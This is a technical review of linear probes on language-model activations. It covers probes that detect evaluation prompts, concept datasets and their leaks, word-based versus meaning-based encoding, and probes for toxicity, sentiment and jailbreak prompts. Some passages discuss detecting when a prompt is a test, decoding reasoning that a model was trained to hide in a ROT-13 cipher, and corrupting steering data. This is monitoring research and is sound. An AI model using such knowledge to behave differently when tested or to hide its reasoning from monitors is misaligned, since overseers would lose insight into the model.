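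Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a crossed set to isolate whether a prompt is a test. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user messages, so purpose and format vary together. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained on such data made both errors from the toy example. When a language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, and it missed every casual test prompt. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the false alarms fell to 7.2% and it detected every casual test prompt.

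This is strong evidence that the first probe had learned the format, but weaker evidence that the second had learned the purpose, because the source of the text still varied with the label. The user messages in both formats came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations, while the test prompts came from other datasets, so a probe could do well by recognising what ShareGPT users tend to ask about.

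Crossing also quickly becomes harder as confounds are added. With two values for each property, each additional confound doubles the number of combinations, so crossing deference with politeness, length and topic takes 16. Crossing one companion is manageable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, for example, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) varied praise independently of whether the user's claim was correct. Devbunova crossed format but matched length by sampling. The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user messages 113, so Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length ranges and drew equally many messages from each.

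### The Toronto study of four concepts

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure, on the same models, to four concepts. They chose the concepts somewhat arbitrarily, but the set is varied, with an attitude (ambition), a mental process (investigation), a social concept (democracy) and an emotion (envy). Because the method was the same for all four, their scores are easier to compare than scores from separate papers.

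The researchers first defined each concept. They defined envy, for example, as resentment or discontent at another person's perceived advantage, which the subject lacks and wants. They then cut English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into 30,000 templates of one to three consecutive sentences, and filtered out those that were incoherent or not about people. For each template, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both copying the template's sentence structure. The setting changed every five examples, from the workplace to sports to social media. In one template, Miss Anstice says with decision that she wants the girls to understand something. The text with ambition is: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. The text without it is: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

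GPT-4o doesn't always follow such instructions, so the researchers also used it to classify every text according to the definition, and kept only pairs whose two texts got opposite labels. They also discarded pairs that named the concept outright, for example with a word built on "ambit" or "aspir". GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 98% of examples for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for investigation and democracy. Four people labelled the examples for ambition and envy, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect). The researchers dropped the doubtful cases before comparing these labels with GPT-4o's, so the 98% and 93% probably overstate its accuracy on the full datasets. Only one person labelled the examples for investigation and democracy.

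They trained linear probes at every layer of seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At each layer they averaged the results of five probes with different random seeds. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B, in percent, for probes that read the last token:

| Concept | Examples | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 32, 20 parameters | Layer 32, 80 parameters |
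|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 81 | 91 | 92 | 73 | 88 |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 83 | 90 | 92 | 77 | 87 |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 79 | 96 | 95 | 86 | 92 |
| Envy | 15,350 | 84 | 95 | 94 | 76 | 87 |

At the input embeddings, accuracy is close to 50%, because the last token on its own contains almost no information about the text. One layer of attention raises it to around 80%.

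Democracy was the easiest of the four concepts to read. At layer 15, its probes scored 94–96% in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 90–95% for envy, 89–91% for ambition and 88–90% for investigation. Dataset size doesn't explain this, since democracy has fewer examples than ambition or envy. The order of the other three is less certain, because envy had the lowest score, 87%, in the last layer of the small Qwen model.

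The last two columns of the table come from a test of probe size. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the 4,096 numbers of an activation to the few directions along which the Gutenberg templates vary most, and trained the probe on those. With 20 directions in the last layer, democracy still scored 84–86% in the three models, and the other concepts scored 70–77%. At 80 directions the gains were already diminishing. At layer 15, democracy had no consistent advantage. The researchers take the good results of small probes as evidence that the models encode the concepts. A low score at 20 directions shows that a concept is mostly not among the main ways in which sentences from old books differ. It doesn't show that the concept is spread over many dimensions, because a linear probe only ever uses one direction.

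Vocabulary may explain why democracy is so easy to isolate. The researchers asked GPT-4o to minimise obvious keywords such as "vote", but their filter only removed forms of "democracy" itself. Two of the five positive examples in the paper's appendix mention civic engagement. The study has no text-only baseline to show how much such words matter.

For ambition, a probe on Llama-3-8B's input embeddings, averaged over the whole text, reached 87%. An input embedding depends only on the token, so the average has no information about word order or context and amounts to a compressed word count. Most of the ambition labels can therefore be recovered from the words alone. A probe on the last token in the final layer, after all of the model's processing, was only five points better.

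The researchers argue that this shortcut fails in longer texts. To test whether probes can track a concept through a text, they generated 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs without the concept, joined by two transition sentences that contain it. GPT-4o wrote the stories, and the classifier checked every sentence. The researchers then ran the existing probes after every word, although they had trained them only on texts of one to three sentences. Averaged over the stories, the output of the last-token ambition probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and fell below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all activations did not show this pattern, because two relevant sentences have little weight among 32.

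The last-token result is a useful kind of transfer. The running average failed because of dilution, since it was taken at layer 13, where the activations already contain context. Its failure therefore doesn't show that tracking takes more than a word count, although the researchers conclude that it does. A word count restricted to the current sentence might track ambition quite well, but the study didn't try one. The plots also average over 50 stories, which hides errors in individual stories, and the researchers used the same stories to choose the layer.

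The best layer for tracking a concept differed widely between models. For investigation, it was layer 6 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Democracy's best layer was the earliest, or tied for earliest, in six of the seven models, which would fit a concept that depends heavily on vocabulary.

As a control, the researchers trained probes on random labels or on activations from random input tokens. Accuracy on the real test set dropped to about 50% in every layer of every model. They take this as evidence that the probes rely on information in the activations and aren't learning the concepts on their own. But as with the swearing detector, this control can't rule out that a probe only detects telltale words.

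Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. One model wrote all the examples from the same prompts, so the test accuracy may not reflect performance on truly new text. They checked only samples of the texts against their templates, and subtle patterns may still reveal the labels. The annotators were students, some examples were quite subjective, and the amount of labelling error is unknown. They also caution that a probe's accuracy can come partly from the probe and partly from the model, and that other concepts may behave differently.

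### What generated pairs still leak

The prompts in the Toronto study suggest that some probes may detect more than the intended concept. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the concept obvious in the positive texts, and to write negative texts that were irrelevant to the concept and didn't show its opposite either. The democracy probe therefore never had to distinguish democracy from dictatorship. The ambition prompt also required ambition to appear in a positive way, so an ambition probe may partly detect optimism. The envy examples in the appendix contain discontent and suppressed sighs, while their counterparts are mostly cheerful, so an envy probe may partly detect unhappiness. Hard negatives, such as texts about a grieving character who envies nobody, would address this.

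The risk is greater when only one side comes from a language model. MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical papers with invented ones written by a model, and the six surface numbers of Namjoo and colleagues separate them with an AUROC of 0.82. Length alone gives 0.71, so the two kinds of text differ in style as well as length. Rewriting can also leave traces. When Devbunova used a model to rewrite user messages as benchmark questions, the model sometimes filled in an answer. These answers weakened the measured effect of format. The original probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the answers were removed, and 94–95% afterwards.

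Asking a language model for hard negatives doesn't guarantee hard ones. In work on document search, *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that generated negatives often drifted off topic or became vague, and that the search model soon learned to reject them. Negatives from real documents remained difficult throughout training. Pairs can also be too similar to contrast, so *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automatically builds contrasts between related words, has to reject pairs such as "belief" and "trust". It also rejects clues that contain the target word or a variant of it, such as "teaching" for "teacher".

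*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses pairs from 14 models made by five companies to dilute the habits of any one model, and keeps a pair only if all the models that contributed to it agree on its label. Using many models can't remove habits that they share. Requiring agreement also discards ambiguous cases, so probes will probably look better on these pairs than on ordinary text.

Systematic leaks like these do more damage than random labelling errors. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on each side is wrong at random, the difference in means becomes, on average,

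$$\Delta\mu' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\Delta\mu$$

With 20% errors, the vector shrinks to 60% of its length but still points the same way. A leak adds a second vector that rotates the direction, as politeness did in the toy example, and more examples of the same kind don't correct the rotation. Consistent with this, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that corrupting up to 20% of a contrast set has very limited effects on steering, although a deliberate attacker can still introduce an unwanted second behaviour.

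The easiest check for leaks is to train a classifier on surface features such as length, negation and hedging. Both members of a pair should go in the training set or both in the test set, or the test texts will have near-copies in the training data. If the classifier beats chance, the researcher can remove the worst pairs. Namjoo and colleagues did this for TruthfulQA until the AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Their method only removes leaks that its six features capture.

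Another check asks how well a meaningless direction would do. For pairs with activations $a_i$ and $b_i$, Noël gives each difference a random sign $s_i$, either +1 or −1, before averaging:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

Any consistent difference between the positive texts and their counterparts now mostly cancels. On a published set of 204 pairs about awareness of being tested, directions computed this way still reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the scoring method picks the best of many layers. This control shows when a score is no better than chance, as random labels do, but it doesn't detect leaks.

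Detecting an unanticipated leak requires test examples from a different source, ideally ones whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 queries written this way to test probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B were right 79% of the time on the property that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for the stronger text-only classifiers.

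## Why some concepts are encoded by meaning and not by words

Swearing is easy to detect from vocabulary alone, but envy is harder. "She congratulated her sister on the new house and lay awake all night" suggests envy, though no single word in it does. "I envy anyone who hasn't read this book yet" uses the word but expresses no resentment.

A concept is encoded lexically if it can be recovered from which words occur, and semantically if it can be recovered from what the text means in context, even when the words vary or mislead. Most concepts fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall depends partly on the dataset. Word choice can be enough to detect even concepts that seem to depend on meaning. In the Toronto study, a probe for ambition reached 87% using averaged input embeddings, which contain no word order or context. Word counts also do well on toxicity and sentiment.

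The usual check is a text-only baseline, which may use word counts, counts of short sequences of words or letters, or vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model. An input-layer baseline trains the same kind of probe on the model's own input embeddings. If either baseline performs as well as the probe on deeper activations, the dataset gives no evidence that those activations add anything. This doesn't show that the probe relies on words, because a probe can use either words or meaning when both predict the label.

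To test whether a model encodes a concept by meaning or by words, researchers have to separate the two. They can use text whose words suggest the wrong label, or keep the meaning and change the words through paraphrase, translation or a cipher. But paraphrases often keep some of the original words, and translations keep names and numbers. A cipher removes every familiar word, but it always replaces a given word with the same string, so a model could pass the test by internally recovering the English words, without representing anything more abstract.

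### Why adding up words fails on "not bad"

Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed vector $e$, adds up the vectors in a text and scores the sum with weights $w$. The word "not" contributes the same amount to "not good" and "not bad", so it cancels when we compare them:

$$s(\text{not bad}) - s(\text{not good}) = w\cdot e_{\text{bad}} - w\cdot e_{\text{good}} = s(\text{bad}) - s(\text{good})$$

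If a phrase's score is the sum of its words' weights, and "good" scores above "bad", as it should, then "not good" must score above "not bad", whatever the weights. Averaging the word vectors only halves the difference. Counting pairs of adjacent words solves this case, but not "not a bad film" or "nobody could call it bad".

A transformer can solve it more generally. At the token "bad", attention brings in information from "not". Simply adding the two vectors would leave the problem as it was, but the feed-forward network that comes next is nonlinear, so it can respond to the combination. In a toy version, let $x=1$ if "not" is present and $y=1$ if the adjective is "bad" instead of "good". A unit that computes $r=\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ is active only for "not bad", and the score

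$$s = 1 - 2x - 2y + 4r$$

is +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for "bad" and "not good". Once the network has written $r$ into the residual stream, a linear probe can classify all four phrases correctly, which no linear probe on the summed embeddings could do.

### From words to meaning and back

A common account extends this to the whole model. Input embeddings identify words, attention adds context, the middle layers hold information that helps predict many possible continuations, and the last layers convert that information into predictions of particular words.

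The first two steps follow from the architecture, but how quickly context becomes useful has to be measured. In the Toronto study, a single layer of attention produced most of the improvement in last-token probes.

The middle layers may hold meaning because it helps with prediction, an explanation inferred from how models learn. Training rewards only predicting tokens, but the model can use earlier activations, through attention, to predict later tokens. After "The food was not bad", a mention of a return visit and a friendly remark about the waiter both become more likely, though they share few words. A direction for approval can raise the probability of all such continuations, so training should favour it.

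The closest direct evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. For 11 of the concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, next-word error became most dependent on the concept's directions before the concept's readability rose fastest. We would expect this order if prediction drives the learning of concepts, but it doesn't prove that it does. The concepts were also properties such as part of speech, word frequency and the type of a named entity, so the result may not extend to concepts like deference or envy.

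*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) mixed the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into ordinary sentences. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. A categorical representation evidently replaces the raw input at that depth, but the experiment can't show whether that representation encodes the idea of a country or its name.

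The same paper's evidence about the last layers comes from a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. The researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. In general, the lens rarely matched the model's next token in early layers, matched it somewhat more often in the middle, and matched it far more often in the last few. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, the listed words also tended to persist from one token to the next, as a topic or task would.

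A smooth passage from words to meaning would also require word identity to fade as meaning builds up. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a messier pattern. They trained probes at every layer of several Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and sentence-embedding models to identify the input token. It was easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It then became partly recoverable again before another decline near the output. (This recovery concerns the token the model has just processed, so it is separate from the last layers' turn towards the next one.)

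Rizwan and colleagues also tested meaning, using a text, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses the text's words. An invented example would be "A black dog sits on a white sofa", "There is a dark-coated dog on the pale couch" and "A white dog sits on a black sofa". Writing $a$, $p$ and $d$ for their activations and $D$ for the distance between two of them, a layer passes if

$$D(a,p) < \min\{D(a,d),\, D(p,d)\}$$

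A layer that placed the three at random would pass a third of the time. Layers near the middle failed most often, and word identity was also hardest to recover there. Models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably in later layers, but shared words affected the distances in every layer. Even models trained to place similar meanings close together did poorly when only a colour, a size or the relation between two things changed.

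These distances depend on the whole activation, whereas a linear probe uses one direction and can ignore the rest. So a probe could still read a concept at a layer that fails the paraphrase test. But this doesn't explain everything, because performance on the researchers' classification tasks, which use trained linear classifiers, also dipped between about 40% and 60% of the depth. In Claude, the Anthropic researchers found persistent abstract content in that range. The models and measurements differ too much to say which result is typical.

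Deep layers retain much of the information about which words occurred, and this is the more important finding for anyone training a probe. A probe that reads from a deep layer can still learn to detect particular words instead of the concept.

### When the words mislead

*Structured but Silent* compares probes with text-only baselines on ordinary and misleading wording. The probes predict three yes-or-no properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes something, such as by making a booking. The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 requests, using the activation at the end of each prompt.

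Each misleading request suggests the wrong label for one property. In one of them, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. A classifier gets credit here only if it predicts all three properties correctly, which random guessing would do 12.5% of the time:

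| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests (%) | 220 misleading requests (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 60.5 | 33.6 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| Counts that include letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 | 50.1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 | 46.9 |

The probe's lead over the word counts doubles from 11 points to 22, so it must use information that the word counts don't capture. Probes on three other models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, gave similar results. But the Llama probe, which looked nearly perfect on an ordinary test, gets two in five misleading requests wrong. Llama's encoding of these properties reflects meaning more than a word count does, but it still depends heavily on wording. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change in source, since GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, while the training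 requests came from benchmarks and smaller models.

On ordinary requests, the probe classified all three properties with at least 97% accuracy. When the wording disguised the property, accuracy fell by very different amounts. It was still 97% for whether something would change, compared with 79% using word counts, but only 73% for the need for outside information and 67% for the need for processing.

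The property that held up best, whether a request changes anything, is also the one defined most by wording. The researchers labelled it strictly by the request's verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user plainly intends to book one. A probe for this property has to identify the verb that expresses the request, but not the user's purpose. No such marker shows whether a request needs processing, and word counts scored only 44% on that property, worse than chance, as expected when the words are chosen to mislead.

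Programming constructs are an even clearer case of concepts with reliable markers. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained probes for 24 Python constructs, such as loops and imports, on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Every example contains the construct's keyword. In the positive examples the keyword is part of the construct, as in `for x in items:`, and in the negative ones it appears in a comment, a string or a variable name, as in `# wait for the reply`. The probes therefore couldn't determine the label from the keyword's presence alone, yet they scored between 97.6% and 99.7% at each of the model's 28 layers.

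By contrast, last-token probes for the Toronto study's four concepts gained 7 to 17 points between the first and fifteenth layers of Llama-3-8B. The models and datasets differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a keyword's role usually depends on a nearby symbol, such as a quotation mark or a hash, which a single layer of attention can find. The grammar also determines every keyword's label exactly, whereas people disagree about what counts as envy. However, a simple program that checks for those symbols might do as well as the keyword probes, so their high scores are weak evidence that the model has an abstract concept of a loop.

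Wilam also tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. Switching off the neurons specific to a construct had a clear selective effect for "import", "try", "while" and "assert". For "break", the effect was smaller than that of switching off the same number of random neurons. There was no measurable effect for constructs with very few specific neurons, although the probes exceeded 97% on those too.

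### Enciphered and translated text

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces the familiar words by shifting each letter 13 places, so that "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". They asked it 50 questions about state capitals. In one, they asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify first Sally Ride and then California.

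Fang and Marks built a direction for each of these intermediate concepts from plain English. For Sally Ride, for example, they took the activation at the end of her name and subtracted the activations for random words. They compared each direction with the activations at every token of the enciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the reasoning mentioned the concept, even though the direction came from text with no enciphered words. The method worked best near layer 20 of 80.

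Fang and Marks also used the logit lens, an older tool that converts activations from earlier layers into word scores, as the model normally does only at its final step. It recovered the English word behind each enciphered word best near layer 58. Concept directions work in early layers, while this word readout works in late ones, which fits the idea that models shift towards representing particular words near the output.

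It is less certain that the early directions represent meaning, because the model may restore the English name and process that. The fine-tuning was also light and used translations of the original model's own English reasoning. Fang and Marks point out that this may have preserved the model's English activations, and that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely.

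Translation changes grammar as well as spelling, which makes it a harder test. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) used activations from XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to train probes to tell correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in each of 17 languages, then tested each probe on the other 16. Across the 272 pairs, transfer was worse between languages whose grammars differed more, with a correlation of −0.66. This is consistent with similar languages sharing part of their representation. But languages with similar grammar often share vocabulary and word endings, so some of the transfer could come from those similarities. In four of the languages, the probes did no better than chance even on the language they were trained on.

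Other work on grammar reports broader transfer, at least from English. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on English sentences, tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin, and concluded that the models encode grammaticality in a way that is general across languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on other languages transferred less well than those trained on English, which fits a representation dominated by English. Successful transfer from English is therefore weak evidence of how well a concept would transfer between, say, Swedish and Japanese.

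There is less evidence on high-level concepts, as this report uses the term, than on grammar. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) moved factual content, such as which country a sentence is about, between separately trained models that each knew one language. Inserting an activation from the same language switched the answer to the other country's capital 98% of the time. Inserting one from the English model, after a rotation to match the two models' coordinates, did so 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for random vectors. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) estimated a steering direction from five languages and used it to reduce harmful tool use in Arabic by 22 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B. Both results come from interventions, so they support shared representations but don't show how accurately a probe for deference or deception would work in a new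 language.

### Reading activations through the vocabulary

The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes every activation with words from the model's own vocabulary, so it requires neither labelled examples nor a concept chosen in advance.

The method estimates what would happen if one changed an activation slightly. It calculates how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would shift the final-layer activation at the same token and every later one. Averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts, these effects give one matrix per layer:

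$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. The logit lens is the same method without $J_\ell$, so it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what an activation makes the model likely to say in general from what the model says next in a particular prompt. Anthropic describes the result as a list of what Claude could talk about if asked.

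The researchers call the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can explain the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access. To test its role, they split the representations of various concepts into this part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped one part of the chosen concept's representation for that of another concept. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they swapped the J-space part, and 5% of the time when they swapped the remainder.

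The lens captures a small part of the activation, but that part matters a great deal for what the model can report. Soccer suits the lens well because it has a common one-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears only as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. The researchers expect some abstract concepts to be spread over so many tokens that the list is hard to interpret, even if the model represents the concept as a single direction. A stance such as "agrees with the user despite evidence to the contrary" could easily be one of these concepts. The researchers have extended the method to phrases, but think the extension needs work.

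A model can use a concept that has a good name without that name appearing among the top words in the lens. In one experiment, Claude was asked to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words. The word did appear when Claude was asked which part of speech would come next. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar result for Spanish, where an intervention disrupted the model's ability to name the language but not to process it. Removing the strongest word directions also left sentiment classification almost intact, but reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions to near zero.

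The geometry of the vocabulary may be part of the reason. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) compared concept directions in 17 models with the directions along which the models' output word vectors vary most. Directions computed from activations lay mostly where the word vectors vary little, while differences between the word vectors themselves lay where they vary a lot. An activation's component along a low-variance direction barely changes the word scores, so a direct vocabulary readout gives it little weight, but a probe can weight it as heavily as needed. The Jacobian lens transforms activations before scoring them, which may reduce this underweighting. The study is only indirect evidence about abstract concepts, because its 27 concepts were mostly grammatical forms and word pairs such as male and female.

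The model may still represent a concept, and even use it, when the concept doesn't appear in the lens. The capability study, which didn't use a lens, found a similar gap between what probes could detect in the activations and what the model answered. When asked to classify the 920 ordinary requests itself, Llama-3.1-8B got all three properties right for 68% of them, compared with 94% for the probes. The probes were right and the model was wrong for 30% of the requests, while the reverse was true for 4%. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model's prompt contained four examples.

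## Toxicity, sentiment, emotion and moral judgement

Toxicity, sentiment, emotion and moral judgement are often expressed in the same words. An angry insult is toxic, negative and emotional, and it may also accuse someone of wrongdoing, so a probe trained on angry insults could be detecting any of the four. Each is also easy to confuse with a closely related concept.

Toxic language is abusive in itself, like a slur or a threat. It doesn't depend on whether the topic is dangerous, since someone can ask politely for a nerve gas recipe or hurl abuse about a person's parking. Sentiment is how favourable a text is towards its subject, on a scale from negative to positive. An emotion is a state that a particular person is in, and emotions as different as fear and grief can be equally unpleasant. "I cried for an hour when the series ended" expresses sadness but is favourable towards the series.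 A moral judgement applies a moral standard, such as fairness or honesty, to what someone did. Disapproval is broader, since people also disapprove of acts that are rude or unwise but not necessarily immoral, such as interrupting a speaker or skipping a safety check.

In these invented examples, the wording is a poor guide to the meaning:

| Text | What the words suggest | What the text means |
|---|---|---|
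| A complaint that quotes the slur a manager used | The writer is abusive | The writer is reporting abuse |
| "Brilliant work, you've deleted the only copy." | Praise | Criticism, and probably anger |
| "He held the puppy under the water until it stopped moving, then went in for lunch." | Nothing much | Serious cruelty, calmly told |

### What word counts can detect

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) compares linear probes with a text-only baseline that counts words and word pairs. The probes on Qwen-2.5-7B activations had an AUROC of 0.976 for toxicity, 0.975 for sentiment and 0.974 for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. Lee and Kondor also transferred the probes to a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, without new labels, and ran the transferred probes and the baseline on two harder tests. One test leaves out every text that contains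 any of the 50 words most useful to the baseline. The other uses positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary.

| Concept | Classifier | Standard test | Without cue words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Word counts | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| Toxicity | Transferred probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | Word counts | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Transferred probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
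| Jailbreak prompts | Word counts | 0.982 | none left | 0.828 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Transferred probe | 0.934 | none left | 0.778 |

On the standard test, jailbreak prompts are the easiest of the three to detect from words, and word counts beat the original probe. This is mostly because the jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat, a dataset of messages to a chatbot, have a distinctive vocabulary. Every jailbreak prompt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 cue words, so none remained after Lee and Kondor removed the prompts containing those words. With only 25 labelled examples, the word-count baseline averaged 0.84. Because a high score can simply mean that the dataset is easy, these results provide little evidence of whether Qwen represents an attempt to get around its safety training.

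Toxicity also has strong word cues, but the activations add information beyond them. When toxic and non-toxic texts use similar vocabulary, the transferred probe beats the baseline by about 15 points. The cue-word test is a less fair comparison because it removes exactly the words the baseline depends on. It may also help the probe, whose score rises slightly, by removing harmless texts that contain alarming words.

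For sentiment, the probe scores highest on every test. Lee and Kondor attribute this to negation and sarcasm. That is plausible, but they give no separate scores for negated or sarcastic sentences. Word pairs can capture the negation in "not bad", but not the sarcasm in "brilliant work" when it is said to someone who has just deleted a file. The baseline's score also barely dropped on the test with similar vocabulary, so the matching can't have removed many of the words that signal sentiment.

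Harmful topics seem harder to detect than toxic language. Lee and Kondor's probe for harmful content reached 0.791 in the same model where the toxicity probe reached 0.976. The datasets differ, but the result is consistent with the false alarms Tsatsos found on requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Whether a text is harmful often depends on what a reader could do with it.

### The quoted slur

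A model can also recognise toxic language without producing any. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark, after which the model may predict a harmless word such as "removed". They broke down Gemma-2-2B's computations into sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token.

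Removing the features that were important only for the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. The score barely changed, to 101.8, when the features important only for the token were removed, but the prediction changed every time. The model's output therefore does not reliably show whether its activations represent the toxic wording.

This doesn't show whether the probe distinguishes using a slur from quoting one. A high score on a quoted slur is correct if the label means "contains toxic wording" and wrong if it means "the writer is abusive". To isolate the second concept, a researcher needs reported abuse as hard negatives. Palit and colleagues also found that a few strongly active features dominate the toxicity score, while truthfulness depends on a more diffuse set. We would expect this if toxicity has a few reliable cues.

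Hate speech without such cues may be harder to detect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a method for suppressing toxic output was 100% safe on explicit prompts and 98.5% safe on implicit hate speech. But the drop is small, and the test measured what a model wrote rather than what a probe could detect.

### Moving a probe to another model

Lee and Kondor base their transfer method on a proof about two models that give identical scores to every possible next token on every input. Under mild conditions, the final activations of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, plus perhaps a constant. Every linear probe on one model therefore has an exact counterpart on the other. Real models don't agree perfectly, so in practice the counterpart is approximate.

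To find it, they stack the weights of 11 probes into a matrix $W$, with one row per probe. Most directions in the activation space have no effect on any of the 11 scores, and the method discards them. A singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, gives the directions that remain, so each activation $h_A$ in the first model shrinks to at most 11 numbers:

$$z = V^\top h_A$$

They call this reduced space the probe-visible quotient. Next, they run the same unlabelled texts through both models and use regression to find a matrix $M$ that predicts $z$ from the second model's activations $h_B$. A probe with weights $w$ can then score text in the second model:

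$$s = (V^\top w)\cdot M h_B + b$$

Probes transferred from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, scored 0.972 for sentiment, 0.926 for toxicity and 0.669 for jailbreak prompts. The three scores were between 0.51 and 0.58 in a control model with random weights.

The concept with the strongest word baseline transferred worst, so strong word cues don't guarantee that a probe will transfer to another model. The sentiment result is impressive, but this kind of transfer changes the model and keeps the dataset, so the transferred probe can rely on the same dataset quirks as the original.

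A set of probes is worse at detecting concepts it doesn't cover. When Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of a smaller set, their method scored 0.677 for that concept on Mistral, compared with 0.929 for a method that maps the whole activation. They count this as an advantage, because their method can show that its probes don't cover a concept. That warning is useful, but the simpler whole-activation method was better at detecting privacy violations.

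### Extreme and subtle contrasts

A dataset can also be easy because it compares extremes. In *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), researchers at the University of Manchester used human ratings of how concrete or abstract things are. Probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models accurately separated very abstract from very concrete examples, even in shallow layers. Finer distinctions were harder. Across models, these were consistently easiest in the middle of the scale, harder among concrete examples, and hardest among abstract ones.

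The study's results suggest that differences in abstractness are hard to detect among abstract concepts, but they don't show that abstract concepts are the hardest to isolate. People may also find these differences harder to rate, so some of the difficulty could come from the labels. Similarly, a toxicity or emotion probe trained on slurs and friendly greetings may have a high score and still be unable to rank two mildly unpleasant comments.

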